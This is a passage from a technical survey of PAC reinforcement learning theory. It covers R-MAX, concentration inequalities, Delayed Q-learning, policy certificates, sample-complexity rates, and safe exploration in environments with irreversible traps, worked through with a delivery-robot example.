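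| Simulation lemma | A discount factor below 1, or a fixed horizon | Small model errors can add up without limit |
| Optimism | A correct upper limit on value | The agent may never try the best action |
| Counting unknown visits | Finitely many pairs | The agent may keep finding unknown actions forever |

The analysis of R-MAX measures loss from the agent's current state, so the argument doesn't need resets. According to Strehl and colleagues, the first proof that an agent can learn with a polynomial amount of experience, by Fiechter in 1994, gave the agent an action that returned it to a starting state. Because R-MAX's loss is measured from the current state, the bound excludes the value an agent permanently loses by entering a trap, even though optimism may lead it to try the action that takes it there.

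### Data that depend on each other

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent trials, but whether the robot tries a pair again can depend on how its earlier tries turned out.

For R-MAX, the Markov property solves this problem. We can treat the outcomes for each pair as a long list drawn before the run starts, with each visit revealing the next entry. The robot's experience has the same distribution as before, because each outcome depends only on the current state and action. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the first m entries of each list, whether or not the robot reaches them all. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li, Wiewiora and colleagues, 2006) uses a formal version of this argument, in which the probability that an agent visits a pair m times and sees a particular sequence of outcomes is at most the probability of drawing that sequence independently.

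The list argument is less useful when a proof adds up errors from many different pairs, visited in an order that depends on earlier outcomes, so such proofs use martingale inequalities. A sequence of errors X₁, …, X_n is a martingale difference sequence if each error averages zero given everything that happened before it.

Hoeffding's proof splits the mean of exp(s(X₁ + … + X_n)) into a product of n separate means, which requires independence. Azuma's inequality removes one factor at a time instead. Given the first n − 1 outcomes, only X_n is still random. If it averages zero and lies in an interval of width 1, the mean of exp(sX_n) is at most exp(s²/8). The proof then treats X_{n−1} in the same way, and so on back to X₁. The result is exp(ns²/8), exactly as in the independent case, so

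P(X₁ + … + X_n ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The robot's 1,060 trials are therefore still enough. Textbooks often state Azuma's inequality for errors between −c and c, which gives exp(−nε²/(2c²)). Using that version with c = 1 would raise the requirement to about 4,240 trials, because the interval is twice as wide.

Strehl and Littman use Azuma's inequality to connect the PAC-MDP criterion with the rewards an agent actually receives. At each step, they compare the expected value of the agent's policy with the reward it received plus the discounted value of its next state. Each difference has an expected value of zero given the past, so the differences largely cancel out over a long run. An agent with few bad steps therefore also has a small average loss when loss is measured using its actual rewards.

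Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the errors, while Freedman's also uses their variance. If no error exceeds b, and the variances of the errors, each calculated given the past, add up to at most v, then

P(X₁ + … + X_n ≥ a) ≤ exp(−a² / (2v + 2ab/3)).

Freedman's inequality, which uses a limit on the variance, needs far fewer samples than Azuma's when events are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of parcels arrive late, and the robot's owner wants to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point with δ = 0.01. The owner needs about 106,000 deliveries with Azuma's inequality and about 4,900 with Freedman's. The smaller figure holds only if the owner already has a limit on the variance. A learning agent usually has to estimate the variance too, which requires additional confidence intervals and another share of δ.

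### An explicit choice in E3

Kearns and Singh's algorithm E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit", came before R-MAX and does not use optimism. It treats a whole state as known once the agent has tried every action in it often enough. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there, a rule Kearns and Singh call "balanced wandering".

In a known state, E3 computes two plans. One earns as much reward as possible without leaving the known states, and the other maximises the chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps. If the second plan has little chance of success, the best policy in the environment must also spend nearly all of those T steps in known states, so the first plan is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the agent can follow the second plan and be reasonably likely to reach an unknown state and learn from it.

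This replaces the optimism step in the proof, while the intervals, the simulation lemma and the limit on unknown visits stay much the same. Strehl and colleagues note that, for discounted rewards, E3 has to stop after polynomial time and output a policy that is near-optimal from its current state. R-MAX needs only one plan, because the high values of unknown actions already lead the agent to explore whenever exploring might increase reward.

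### Interval estimation

R-MAX does not use a state-action pair's data until the m-th visit. If m = 1.27 million and an action has earned nothing in 1,000 attempts, R-MAX still gives it the maximum value for more than a million further visits.

Model-based interval estimation, the algorithm that Strehl and Littman analyse, uses each observation immediately. After every step, it finds the most favourable rewards and transition probabilities within its current confidence intervals and plans as if they were true. Strehl and Littman call this the "Pangloss assumption", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

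The intervals now have to hold after every visit, so the proof needs a union bound over infinitely many possible visit counts. Equal shares of δ would each be zero, so Strehl and Littman make the share for the n-th visit proportional to 1/n². The shares have a finite sum because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. After 1,000 visits to one of the robot's 40 pairs, their formula gives an interval of ±0.11 around the estimated mean reward, compared with ±0.07 when m is fixed at 1,000 in advance. The agent would then assume a reward of at most 0.11, instead of 1, for the move that never earned anything.

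Optimism is also easier to prove. If every interval contains the true value, the true environment is one of the candidates, so the most favourable candidate is at least as good. Strehl and Littman use a known set in the proof to count visits, although the algorithm itself does not use one. Their worst-case bound has the same dependence on S, A, ε and γ as R-MAX's, up to logarithmic factors, so it does not show the benefit of using data sooner.

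That benefit may be small in practice too. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2006) compared a threshold with a bonus proportional to 1/√n in algorithms that update only one pair's value per step. In its experiments, the bonus sometimes had little advantage over the threshold.

### Delayed Q-learning

R-MAX, E3 and interval estimation all store a model, which for the robot contains 400 transition probabilities. Delayed Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that it doesn't store these probabilities, and keeps only one value for each of the 40 state-action pairs, along with a few counters. Strehl, Li, Wiewiora and colleagues proved that it is PAC-MDP, which made it the first model-free algorithm with that guarantee.

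All values start at 20. When the robot has tried a pair m times, it averages over those visits the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, then adds a small margin η. The result replaces the pair's old value only if it is at least η lower. Averaging over many visits reduces the effect of chance, and the added margin keeps the values optimistic with high probability.

Because there is no model, each update requires estimating only one average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. The proof does not need the simulation lemma or a confidence interval for the whole transition distribution. The values in the average may change while the robot collects its m visits, but they can only fall, so the proof can use the values from the start of the batch as an upper bound.

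A state-action pair now counts as known when its estimated value exceeds the true expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state by at most 3η. The agent cannot check this because it does not know the true probabilities, but the definition is used only in the proof. With high probability, the estimated value of an unknown pair is lowered after at most 2m visits to that pair.

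Values start at 20, never fall below 0, and drop by at least η with each update, so each pair can have at most 20/η updates. To keep the loss below 4, as in the R-MAX example, η must be 1/60. This allows 1,200 updates per pair and 48,000 in total. The formula in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* then gives m as about 14.5 million, and the limit on unknown visits is 2 × 14.5 million × 48,000, or about 1.4 trillion.

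For R-MAX, the corresponding limit was 51 million. The advantage of Delayed Q-learning is that its bound grows with SA instead of S²A, but it has worse exponents for the tolerance and the horizon:

SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸).

With four actions and the same γ, δ and tolerance, its limit would be smaller than R-MAX's only in a building with more than a million positions.

### Certificates for the next episode

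The bounds for these algorithms limit the number of bad steps in the whole run, but they do not show how far the robot's policy for the next delivery may fall short of the best one. In *Policy Certificates* (2018), Dann, Li and colleagues show how an optimistic algorithm for episodic tasks can bound that shortfall.

Such an algorithm already computes an upper limit U_k on the best achievable value before episode k. The same confidence set also gives a lower limit L_k on the value of the policy π_k that the agent is about to use. To find it, the algorithm evaluates π_k under the least favourable assumptions the set allows. If the confidence set contains the true environment, then

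Δ_k = V* − V(π_k) ≤ U_k − L_k.

The right-hand side bounds the loss in the next episode, and the agent can calculate it without knowing V* or collecting extra data. Dann and colleagues call it an optimality certificate. Their algorithm also outputs a return certificate, an interval for V(π_k).

In the two-corridor example, where 870 of 1,060 test parcels arrived on time, the confidence interval for the new corridor ran from about 0.77 to 0.87. An optimistic robot chooses the new corridor, with U = 0.87 and L = 0.77, so its certificate is U − L = 0.10. The loss in any one plausible building is at most 0.03. The certificate is correct but looser than it could be, because U and L come from two different buildings, one with q = 0.87 and the other with q = 0.77.

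An algorithm could always give the maximum possible loss as its certificate and never be wrong. Dann and colleagues rule this out by requiring the certificates to shrink. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certificates must be correct, and either their sum or the number of them above each threshold ε must stay within a limit. An algorithm that limits the number above every ε is also uniform-PAC with the same limit, because a loss can exceed ε only when its certificate does.

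The owner can use a certificate to decide when to step in. For example, a hospital could let a doctor choose the treatment whenever a patient's certificate is too large. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the desired tolerance. Certificates are especially useful when patients differ, because after thousands of ordinary cases an algorithm may have a small certificate for a typical patient but still have a large one for a patient with an unusual medical history.

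These certificates cover only the average total reward in an episode. Dann and colleagues suggest certificates for measures such as conditional value at risk as future work.

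## How much experience the bounds require

The R-MAX proof gives an upper bound of about 61 billion bad steps for the robot in a building with only ten positions. Much of that figure comes from the method of proof, and later algorithms and sharper proofs have removed most of the excess. For finite episodic MDPs, the best possible rate is now known up to constant and logarithmic factors.

### The settled rate

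Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. To find a policy with a loss of at most ε, an agent then needs about

SAH³/ε²

episodes. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that no algorithm can beat this rate on every such MDP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that achieves it for every ε. Earlier algorithms matched the best rate only after a long "burn-in". For UCBVI, this was about S³AH³ episodes.

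In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, the largest possible return is 100, so a tolerance of 1 per cent means ε = 1. The rate then gives 10¹⁰ episodes, or 10¹² steps, which would take 32 years at a thousand steps per second. UCBVI's burn-in would be 10¹⁶ episodes.

No one has proved that even 10¹⁰ episodes are enough. The regret bound of Zhang, Chen and colleagues contains the fifth power of ln(SAHK/δ), where K is the number of episodes. With δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees an average loss below 1 only after about 10¹⁹ episodes, even if its unstated constant is 1.

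Each factor in the lower bound comes from a feature of the hard MDPs used in the proof. The agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves down a tree of states to one of many leaves, where it takes one of A actions. The action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except that one combination of departure time, leaf and action makes the good state slightly more likely. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step from a fixed time until the end of the episode, and the bad state gives none.

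The number of combinations is on the order of HSA, which is a million in the example. The good state gives a reward on the order of H, so missing the special combination lowers expected reward by ε if that combination raises the probability of reaching the good state by about ε/H, or one percentage point here. Telling a 51 percent chance from a 50 percent chance takes on the order of (H/ε)² = 10,000 tries. Doing this for a million combinations takes about 10¹⁰ tries.

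If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, it no longer matters when a transition occurs, and the bound loses one factor of H. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a lower bound of order SAH²/ε² and an upper bound that was larger by a factor of S. The dependence on H is also weaker when the tolerance is a fixed share x of the largest return. Then ε = xH, and the rate SAH³/ε² becomes SAH/x², which is linear in H.

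### The key-lock chain

Exploration can take many tries even when nothing is random. Langford's undated lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, illustrate this with a "key-lock" chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state, and all the others send the agent back to the first. The agent receives a reward only for taking the right action in the last state.

Suppose someone picks the right action in each state at random. An agent that never repeats a known mistake makes (A − 1)/2 wrong tries per state on average. A wrong try in the i-th state costs i steps, one for the mistake and i − 1 for the walk back. Adding the S right actions, the average number of steps to the first reward is

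S + (A − 1)S(S + 1)/4.

This is about 93 steps for ten states and four actions, and about 2.25 million for 1,000 states and ten actions.

No algorithm can have a lower average, because trying a wrong action rules out that action but gives no information about which of the remaining actions is right, or about any other state. An algorithm that averages at least 2.25 million steps over all possible chains must need at least that many on at least one of them. It may need far fewer on others, as when an algorithm that always tries action 1 first meets the chain in which action 1 is always right. The lower bound therefore applies to every algorithm, but each algorithm may have a different bad MDP. The number of steps grows like S²A, in line with Langford's lower bound of SA times the horizon when the horizon is about as long as the chain.

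An agent that picks its actions at random needs far more steps, because it must make S right choices in a row by chance. With four actions, this takes about 1.4 million steps on average for ten states and about 1.5 trillion for 20 states. The systematic agent needs 335 steps for 20 states.

### Sampling any state on demand

With a generative model, the agent can test the actions in each state directly, without having to walk back. The ten-state chain then takes 25 samples on average, and the 1,000-state chain takes 5,500, compared with 2.25 million steps without the model.

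Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that a generative model, which lets the agent sample from any state, does not improve the order of the worst-case rate. In the hardest stochastic MDPs, the agent needs most of its data to average out randomness, and choosing where to sample does not reduce the amount needed.

A simulator does allow a simpler algorithm. Certainty equivalence samples every combination of state, action and step equally often, builds a model from the observed frequencies, and returns the best policy for that model. It needs no optimism, because it does not have to explore. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, prove that the number of single samples it needs is of the order of

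SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε² + S²AH⁴ log A/ε².

The earlier bound was SAH⁴ log(SAH/δ)/ε². When δ is extremely small, the new bound is smaller by a factor of H and matches a lower bound in the same paper. In the example with 1,000 states, ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than the earlier one only if δ is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Asking for more than a good policy can also change the rate. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) studies replicable algorithms, which must usually return the same policy when rerun on fresh data. Its upper bound grows like S²A and its lower bound like S², so the dependence on the number of states S becomes quadratic.

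### What structural assumptions buy

A bound that grows with the number of states, S, is no use for a robot that steers by camera, because almost every image is a new state. To remove the dependence on S, theorists assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to others.

Several of these assumptions involve the Bellman error. A candidate value function assigns a value to each state-action pair. Its Bellman error is the difference between that value and the expected reward plus the value it assigns, on average, to the best action in the next state. The true optimal value function has no Bellman error anywhere. The main assumptions are:

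- **Linear features:** The designer describes each state-action pair by d numbers, and the expected reward and the probability of every next state are weighted sums of them.
- **Low rank:** Such features exist, but the agent has to find them.
- **Bellman rank:** Make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate, and enter the candidate's average Bellman error on the states that the policy reaches. If this table has rank B, the errors under B suitable policies determine the errors under all the others.
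- **Bellman-Eluder dimension:** This is the length of the longest list of situations in which each one can expose an error that the earlier ones left hidden. If it is small, the agent can be badly surprised only a few times.

According to Steier, the Bellman-Eluder dimension gives the broadest of these conditions for learning with rich function classes. He reports a rate of d³H⁴/ε² for linear features. The extra factor of H appears because states that share features also share estimation errors.

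With d = 10, the linear rate in the 1,000-state example is 10¹¹ episodes, ten times more than without the assumption. The linear rate stays at 10¹¹ however many states there are, so it is the smaller of the two above 10,000 states.

These bounds also assume that the candidates satisfy realizability and completeness. Realizability means that the true optimal value function is among the candidates. Completeness means that for any candidate, the expected reward plus the expected value it assigns to the next state is also a candidate. Completeness matters because many algorithms fit the values at one step to targets computed from the next step, and a target outside the candidates introduces an error that carries back to earlier steps. Adding candidates can make realizability more likely but destroy completeness, because each new candidate creates a new target. With linear features as defined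 above, both conditions hold because every target is a weighted sum of the features.

Even under realizability, where the true value function is among the candidates, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the horizon H. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) constructs realizable problems with hidden states on which any algorithm may need on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. The agent gets almost no feedback along the way, so it has to try whole sequences of actions.

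Two further assumptions, that the best value depends only on the current observation and action and that transitions are deterministic, reduce the requirement to the order of MA²H⁶ log N/ε³ episodes. Here M is the largest number of hidden states at any step and N is the number of candidate policies. The requirement does not depend on the number of possible images. However, the algorithm has to enumerate all the candidates, which takes too much computation when N is large.

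Data can refute these conditions but can rarely confirm them. The agent cannot check whether the true value function is among the candidates because it does not know that function, and completeness must hold for every candidate in every state. Steier says completeness can rarely be checked in practice, and proposes collecting data with random actions, fitting value functions to part of the data, and measuring their Bellman errors on the rest. If the errors grow with the horizon, the linear model is wrong.

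Passing this test is weak evidence because the test covers only the states that random actions reach. In the ten-state key-lock chain with four actions, a random agent has one chance in 262,144 of going straight from the first state to the last. Steier also warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary neural network features violates realizability and can create false confidence.

### Easier problems and gaps

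The worst-case rate describes MDPs in which the best action is barely better than the others. If the robot's unknown corridor has q = 0.5, it is 0.3 worse than the known one. Hoeffding's inequality then requires only about 30 trips to rule it out with δ = 0.01, compared with 1,060 for a tolerance of 0.05. The robot does not know this gap in advance, so practical algorithms have to adapt to it as they collect data.

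Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the gap of action a in state s at step h as

Δ_h(s, a) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a),

where Q*_h(s, a) is the value of taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. Ruling out an action with gap Δ takes of the order of 1/Δ² tries, and each try costs Δ, so the action contributes about 1/Δ to the regret. Total regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes instead of its square root.

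*Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) notes that gap-dependent regret is much lower once there are enough episodes. The number needed can be very large. A 2021 bound for UCB-Hoeffding, a standard optimistic algorithm, is of order H⁶SA/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. In the 1,000-state example, with Δ_min = 1 and logarithms left out, this bound falls below the worst-case regret bound only after 10²² episodes.

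Zhang, Xue and Zheng's algorithm adjusts its exploration bonus to the observed variance. For deterministic MDPs, they reduce the bound to H^(16/3)SA/Δ_min^(1/3). This moves the crossing point to about 2 × 10¹⁹ episodes, still far beyond any practical run.

Low variance helps much sooner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that when the environment is nearly deterministic, their algorithm's regret is only of order SAH², or 10⁸ in the example. The average loss then falls below 1 after about 10⁸ episodes instead of 10¹⁰. The algorithm does not need to know the variance beforehand.

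The number of episodes required also depends on how easily the agent can reach each state. If a policy takes a particular action in a particular state with probability ρ per episode, the agent needs about 1/ρ episodes on average to sample that pair once. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023) use this fact in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* to derive bounds for individual MDPs. On some MDPs that are easy to explore, their algorithm needs fewer episodes than the worst-case rate, even when its data must be good enough for any reward function chosen later.

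### Predicted and actual sample needs

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compared several bounds with the performance of deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy or its values. They computed complete transition tables, some with tens of millions of states, for 155 deterministic environments taken from Atari games, Procgen game levels and MiniGrid mazes. They ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

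The table compares each bound with the number of steps PPO needed in the environments it solved. A median factor of 20 means that half the predictions were within a factor of 20 of the actual number of steps.

| Basis of the bound | Median factor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trying whole sequences of actions | 72 billion | 0.24 |
| Acting randomly until the agent has visited every state-action pair | 6.3 million | 0.35 |
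| Looking ahead a limited number of steps and ignoring later rewards | 110,000 | 0.69 |
| Exploring every pair systematically | 20 | 0.26 |
| Effective horizon | 31 | 0.81 |

The bound for systematic exploration, S × A × H steps in a deterministic MDP, comes closest in size. But it applies to algorithms like R-MAX and hardly predicts which environments are difficult for PPO.

The effective horizon comes from a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next k actions, continues each with random actions to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. This takes H²A^k m steps in total, and the effective horizon is k + log_A m. A small k is often enough because, in about two-thirds of the 155 environments, the action that does best when random actions follow is also optimal.

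For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the lower bound is more than a hundred times what they needed. In a key-lock problem, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon, so the bound is no better than the worst case.

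In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the environments had a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action. The paper's algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random and fits neural networks to the results. It solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve.

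The gap between worst-case and typical problems also appears without neural networks. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents penalized for departing from a reference policy. On simulated MDPs small enough to represent in tables, the exact constant in the error was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound.

### Do worst-case rates matter for deep reinforcement learning?

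Taken at face value, Langford's lower bound means that nobody can solve the really big problems, yet people solve them every day. He concludes that the theory needs more or different assumptions.

Common training budgets for Atari games provide far less experience than the rate requires. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) uses two of these budgets, 100,000 interactions and 200 million frames. Even if every frame counted as a step, 200 million frames would make only two million 100-step episodes. The rate requires 10 billion episodes for 1,000 states, which is 5,000 times as many, and many Atari games have far more than 1,000 states.

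Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues add that worst-case analysis cannot explain why random exploration works, because random exploration takes exponentially long in the worst case. They also note that even the broadest structural theories require linear or low-rank structure that practical environments may lack. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, acknowledges that the theory's conditions may fail in robotics, recommendation systems and game playing, where practitioners often prefer methods with weaker theoretical support.

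One reply is that the theory explains why popular algorithms fail. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that these algorithms cannot solve games that require sophisticated exploration. Efficient exploration of an MDP requires planning how to reach unfamiliar states, and Q-learning with occasional random actions does not do this. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found that neither PPO nor DQN could solve 36 of their 155 environments within five million steps.

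The successes are also consistent with the lower bounds, which imply only that every algorithm is slow on some MDP in the class. PPO can learn Freeway quickly and still need trillions of steps on a key-lock chain. It is hard to know beforehand which kind of problem an agent faces. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan could calculate the effective horizon only because they already had the complete table of each environment, which is enough to compute the best policy directly.

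The worst-case rates are therefore poor predictors of how long a deep reinforcement learning run will take, but they do limit what anyone can guarantee before the run starts. If all we know about an environment is that it has 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, a PAC guarantee at 1 per cent requires of the order of 10¹⁰ episodes, no matter how quickly PPO learns to play Freeway.

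## Irreversible mistakes and the assumptions that rule them out

Worst-case bounds such as 10¹⁰ episodes assume that the agent can still act after its early mistakes. A robot that falls down the open stairwell on its first trip learns nothing more. The bounds discussed so far avoid this case either by assuming that the agent starts afresh in each episode or by not counting the value it has already lost.

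### Two buildings that look the same

Suppose the robot starts in front of two unmarked doors, A and B. In building 1, door A leads to a room where the robot earns 1 on every step, and door B leads to the stairwell, where it earns 0 forever. In building 2, the doors are swapped. The best policy earns T over T steps in either building.

Let x be the probability that the algorithm picks door A. This probability is the same in both buildings, because the robot has not yet observed anything that differs between them. Therefore

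expected regret in building 1 = (1 − x)T,
expected regret in building 2 = xT.

The two add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the buildings, and its average loss per step there does not shrink toward zero as T grows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives this argument for a single state with two actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In PAC terms, the robot ends up in the stairwell with probability at least one half in one of the buildings, so no guarantee with δ below 0.5 can bound its loss below the full value.

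More computing power does not help, because the observations the robot makes before choosing a door are equally likely in both buildings. More data from elsewhere, such as a million trips around the mail room, does not help for the same reason. The robot can get evidence only by going through a door, and by then it may already be in the stairwell.

Suppose the robot can also wait outside the doors and earn 0.5 per step. If it waits n steps and then picks a door, its regret in the two buildings adds up to n + (T − n), which is again T. A robot that waits forever has a regret of T/2 in each building. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to pick a door has the same expected regret, even though it falls half the time and the waiting robot never falls.

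### Delays and traps

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces linear regret once the agent reaches it. To distinguish traps from temporary losses of reward, Kosoy multiplies the discounted value by 1 − γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and lets γ approach 1. A detour that makes the robot miss its first ten steps of reward lowers this value by 0.40 at γ = 0.95, but by only 0.001 at γ = 0.9999. Falling down the stairs eliminates nearly all of the value at any γ close to 1. An action avoids traps if, in this limit, taking it does not lower the best achievable value.

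An agent can be in a trap before any damage is visible. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot's speed can make a collision unavoidable while the robot is still some distance from the obstacle. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so it is already in a trap if it starts braking 1.5 metres from a stairwell and cannot steer away.

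### What the usual assumptions cost

Resets are the most common way around the problem. If someone carries the robot back to the doors after each episode, a wrong choice spoils only that episode, and the robot then knows which door to take. However, someone must be able to perform the reset, and the reward function may not account for the harm done before it. If the robot falls down the stairs on one in ten trips through the unknown corridor, the 1,060 test trips include about 106 falls. Kosoy argues that guarantees that rely on resets are unsuitable for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters.

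A second assumption is that the MDP is communicating, meaning that from every state some policy eventually reaches every other state. In the example, the stairwell would need a way out. Suppose the robot finds it with probability p on each step. A wrong choice then loses the robot about 1/p steps of reward. If p is one in a million and the robot runs for 100,000 steps, it has less than a 10 per cent chance of ever getting out, even though the building satisfies the assumption. A useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on how long recovery takes. Theorists use the diameter, which is the longest expected time to get from any state to any other using the fastest policy for that pair. Regret bounds for communicating MDPs grow with the diameter.

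The PAC-MDP criterion needs neither assumption, because it measures loss from the state the agent has reached. A robot that picks the wrong door takes one bad step. After that, every action has value 0 and is therefore optimal, so the robot can earn nothing for a million steps and still satisfy a limit of one bad step. Plaut and colleagues object to such criteria because an agent that is already in Hell counts as successful. Kosoy finds the same defect in a version of episodic regret that compares policies within each episode but takes the results of earlier episodes as given.

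### Why exploring agents enter traps

According to Kosoy, algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This happens because an algorithm that permanently stops trying an action has linear regret in any environment where that action is the best one.

Suppose the robot picks one of four actions at random 10 per cent of the time, so it has at least a 2.5 per cent chance of taking any given action on each visit to a position. If one of the four leads into a trap, the robot has at most an 8 per cent chance of surviving 100 visits.

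Designers often reduce random exploration over time, but this helps only if they do so very quickly. If the probability of exploring on the n-th visit is 1/n, the robot still enters the trap eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the probability is 1/n², and the robot takes the dangerous action only when exploring, it avoids the trap forever with probability 2/π, about 64 per cent. But in a building where that action is the best one, the robot is equally likely never to try it.

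Optimistic algorithms steer the agent toward unknown actions, including those that lead to a trap. R-MAX gives every unknown action the maximum value, so the robot heads for the stairwell as soon as the alternatives look worse. If someone carries the robot back up after each fall, R-MAX can send it down again until it has stepped over the edge enough times for that action to count as known.

A large penalty for falling does not prevent the first fall unless the agent already knows which actions lead to one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods that treat safety as a soft constraint, which implicitly assume that the agent learns to be safe by violating the constraint.

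### Exploring outward from a known safe set

The two-door proof works because the robot can't infer anything about either door from what it already knows. If similar actions have similar results, the robot can learn about an action before trying it.

For example, suppose the robot must stop within 1 metre on an unfamiliar floor. It is known to stop within 0.4 metres at 0.5 metres per second, and the designer assumes that the stopping distance grows by at most 2 metres for each extra metre per second. At 0.8 metres per second the robot then needs at most 0.4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1 metre, so it can safely try that speed. If it measures 0.6 metres, the same calculation permits 1 metre per second, and so on until no margin is left. The assumed limit of 2 is a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly an output can change with its input. If the true figure were 5, the robot could need 1.9 metres to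 stop in the first test.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, extend this idea to an agent that learns how a whole system moves, in one unbroken run without resets. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and control input, plus bounded noise. The agent knows which states and inputs the designer allows. Their guarantee makes these assumptions:

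- **Bounded complexity:** The unknown function belongs to a known class of smooth functions, and the designer knows a number that limits how irregular it can be.
- **Lipschitz continuity:** The dynamics, the policies, the rewards and the model's uncertainty all change at a limited rate.
- **A safe starting set:** The agent starts in a known set of states, and a known policy keeps it there under every plausible model. It can also move between any two states of the set within a fixed time without leaving it.
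- **Learnability from data:** The amount the agent can still learn grows more slowly than the number of model updates.
- **Accurate dynamics in the safe set:** The agent already knows the dynamics there to within a given tolerance. Only the result about rewards needs this.

The agent keeps a confidence set of models. It follows only plans that respect the constraints and end in the safe set under every model in the confidence set. Among those plans, it looks for one that would reach a poorly understood state under at least one model. If the agent gets there, it learns about that state. If it ends up somewhere else, it learns that that model was wrong somewhere along the way. The version that maximises reward can revise its plan as new data arrive, without first returning to the safe set.

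With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent satisfies the constraints at every step and finishes exploring after a bounded number of updates. It then has a policy within a constant multiple of ε of the best one in a restricted class. If the assumptions hold, δ here bounds the chance that the agent ever violates a constraint, although in most PAC guarantees δ is not the chance of an accident.

The restricted class contains only policies that satisfy the constraints with a margin and that the agent can reach by gradually changing policies it already knows to be safe. If a much better route lies beyond an unsafe stretch, the agent may never find it, and the guarantee doesn't count that as a loss. The agent can avoid choosing between the two doors because the guarantee doesn't compare it with the best policy overall. The minimum tolerance is proportional to the noise.

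*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) assumes less prior knowledge but also gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes the designer knows at least one control that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, and at least one that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, brings the system to a state where it can be reset. Here ε and ξ limit risk rather than loss. The probability distribution of the state must also vary smoothly with the control, time and position. To set the confidence intervals, the designer also needs limits on how irregular the safety and reset probabilities can be.

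Under these assumptions, every control that the algorithm tries meets both thresholds with high probability. The algorithm stops once its uncertainty is below a threshold η, and the controls it has certified by then can be used later. For sufficiently smooth systems, the proof bounds the number of iterations, N, on the order of η⁻³, and each iteration requires up to the order of N³ trajectories. The total number of trajectories can therefore grow like η⁻¹², so halving η may multiply it by about 4,000.

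"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the result of Prajapat and colleagues, because the threshold applies to each moment separately. If ε is 0.1, up to a tenth of the runs may be outside the safe region at any given moment. These can be different runs each time, so every run could leave the region at some point. If leaving is permanent, as with a fall, every run that leaves is still outside at the end, so at most a tenth can leave, but that could still mean about 100 falls in 1,000 test runs.

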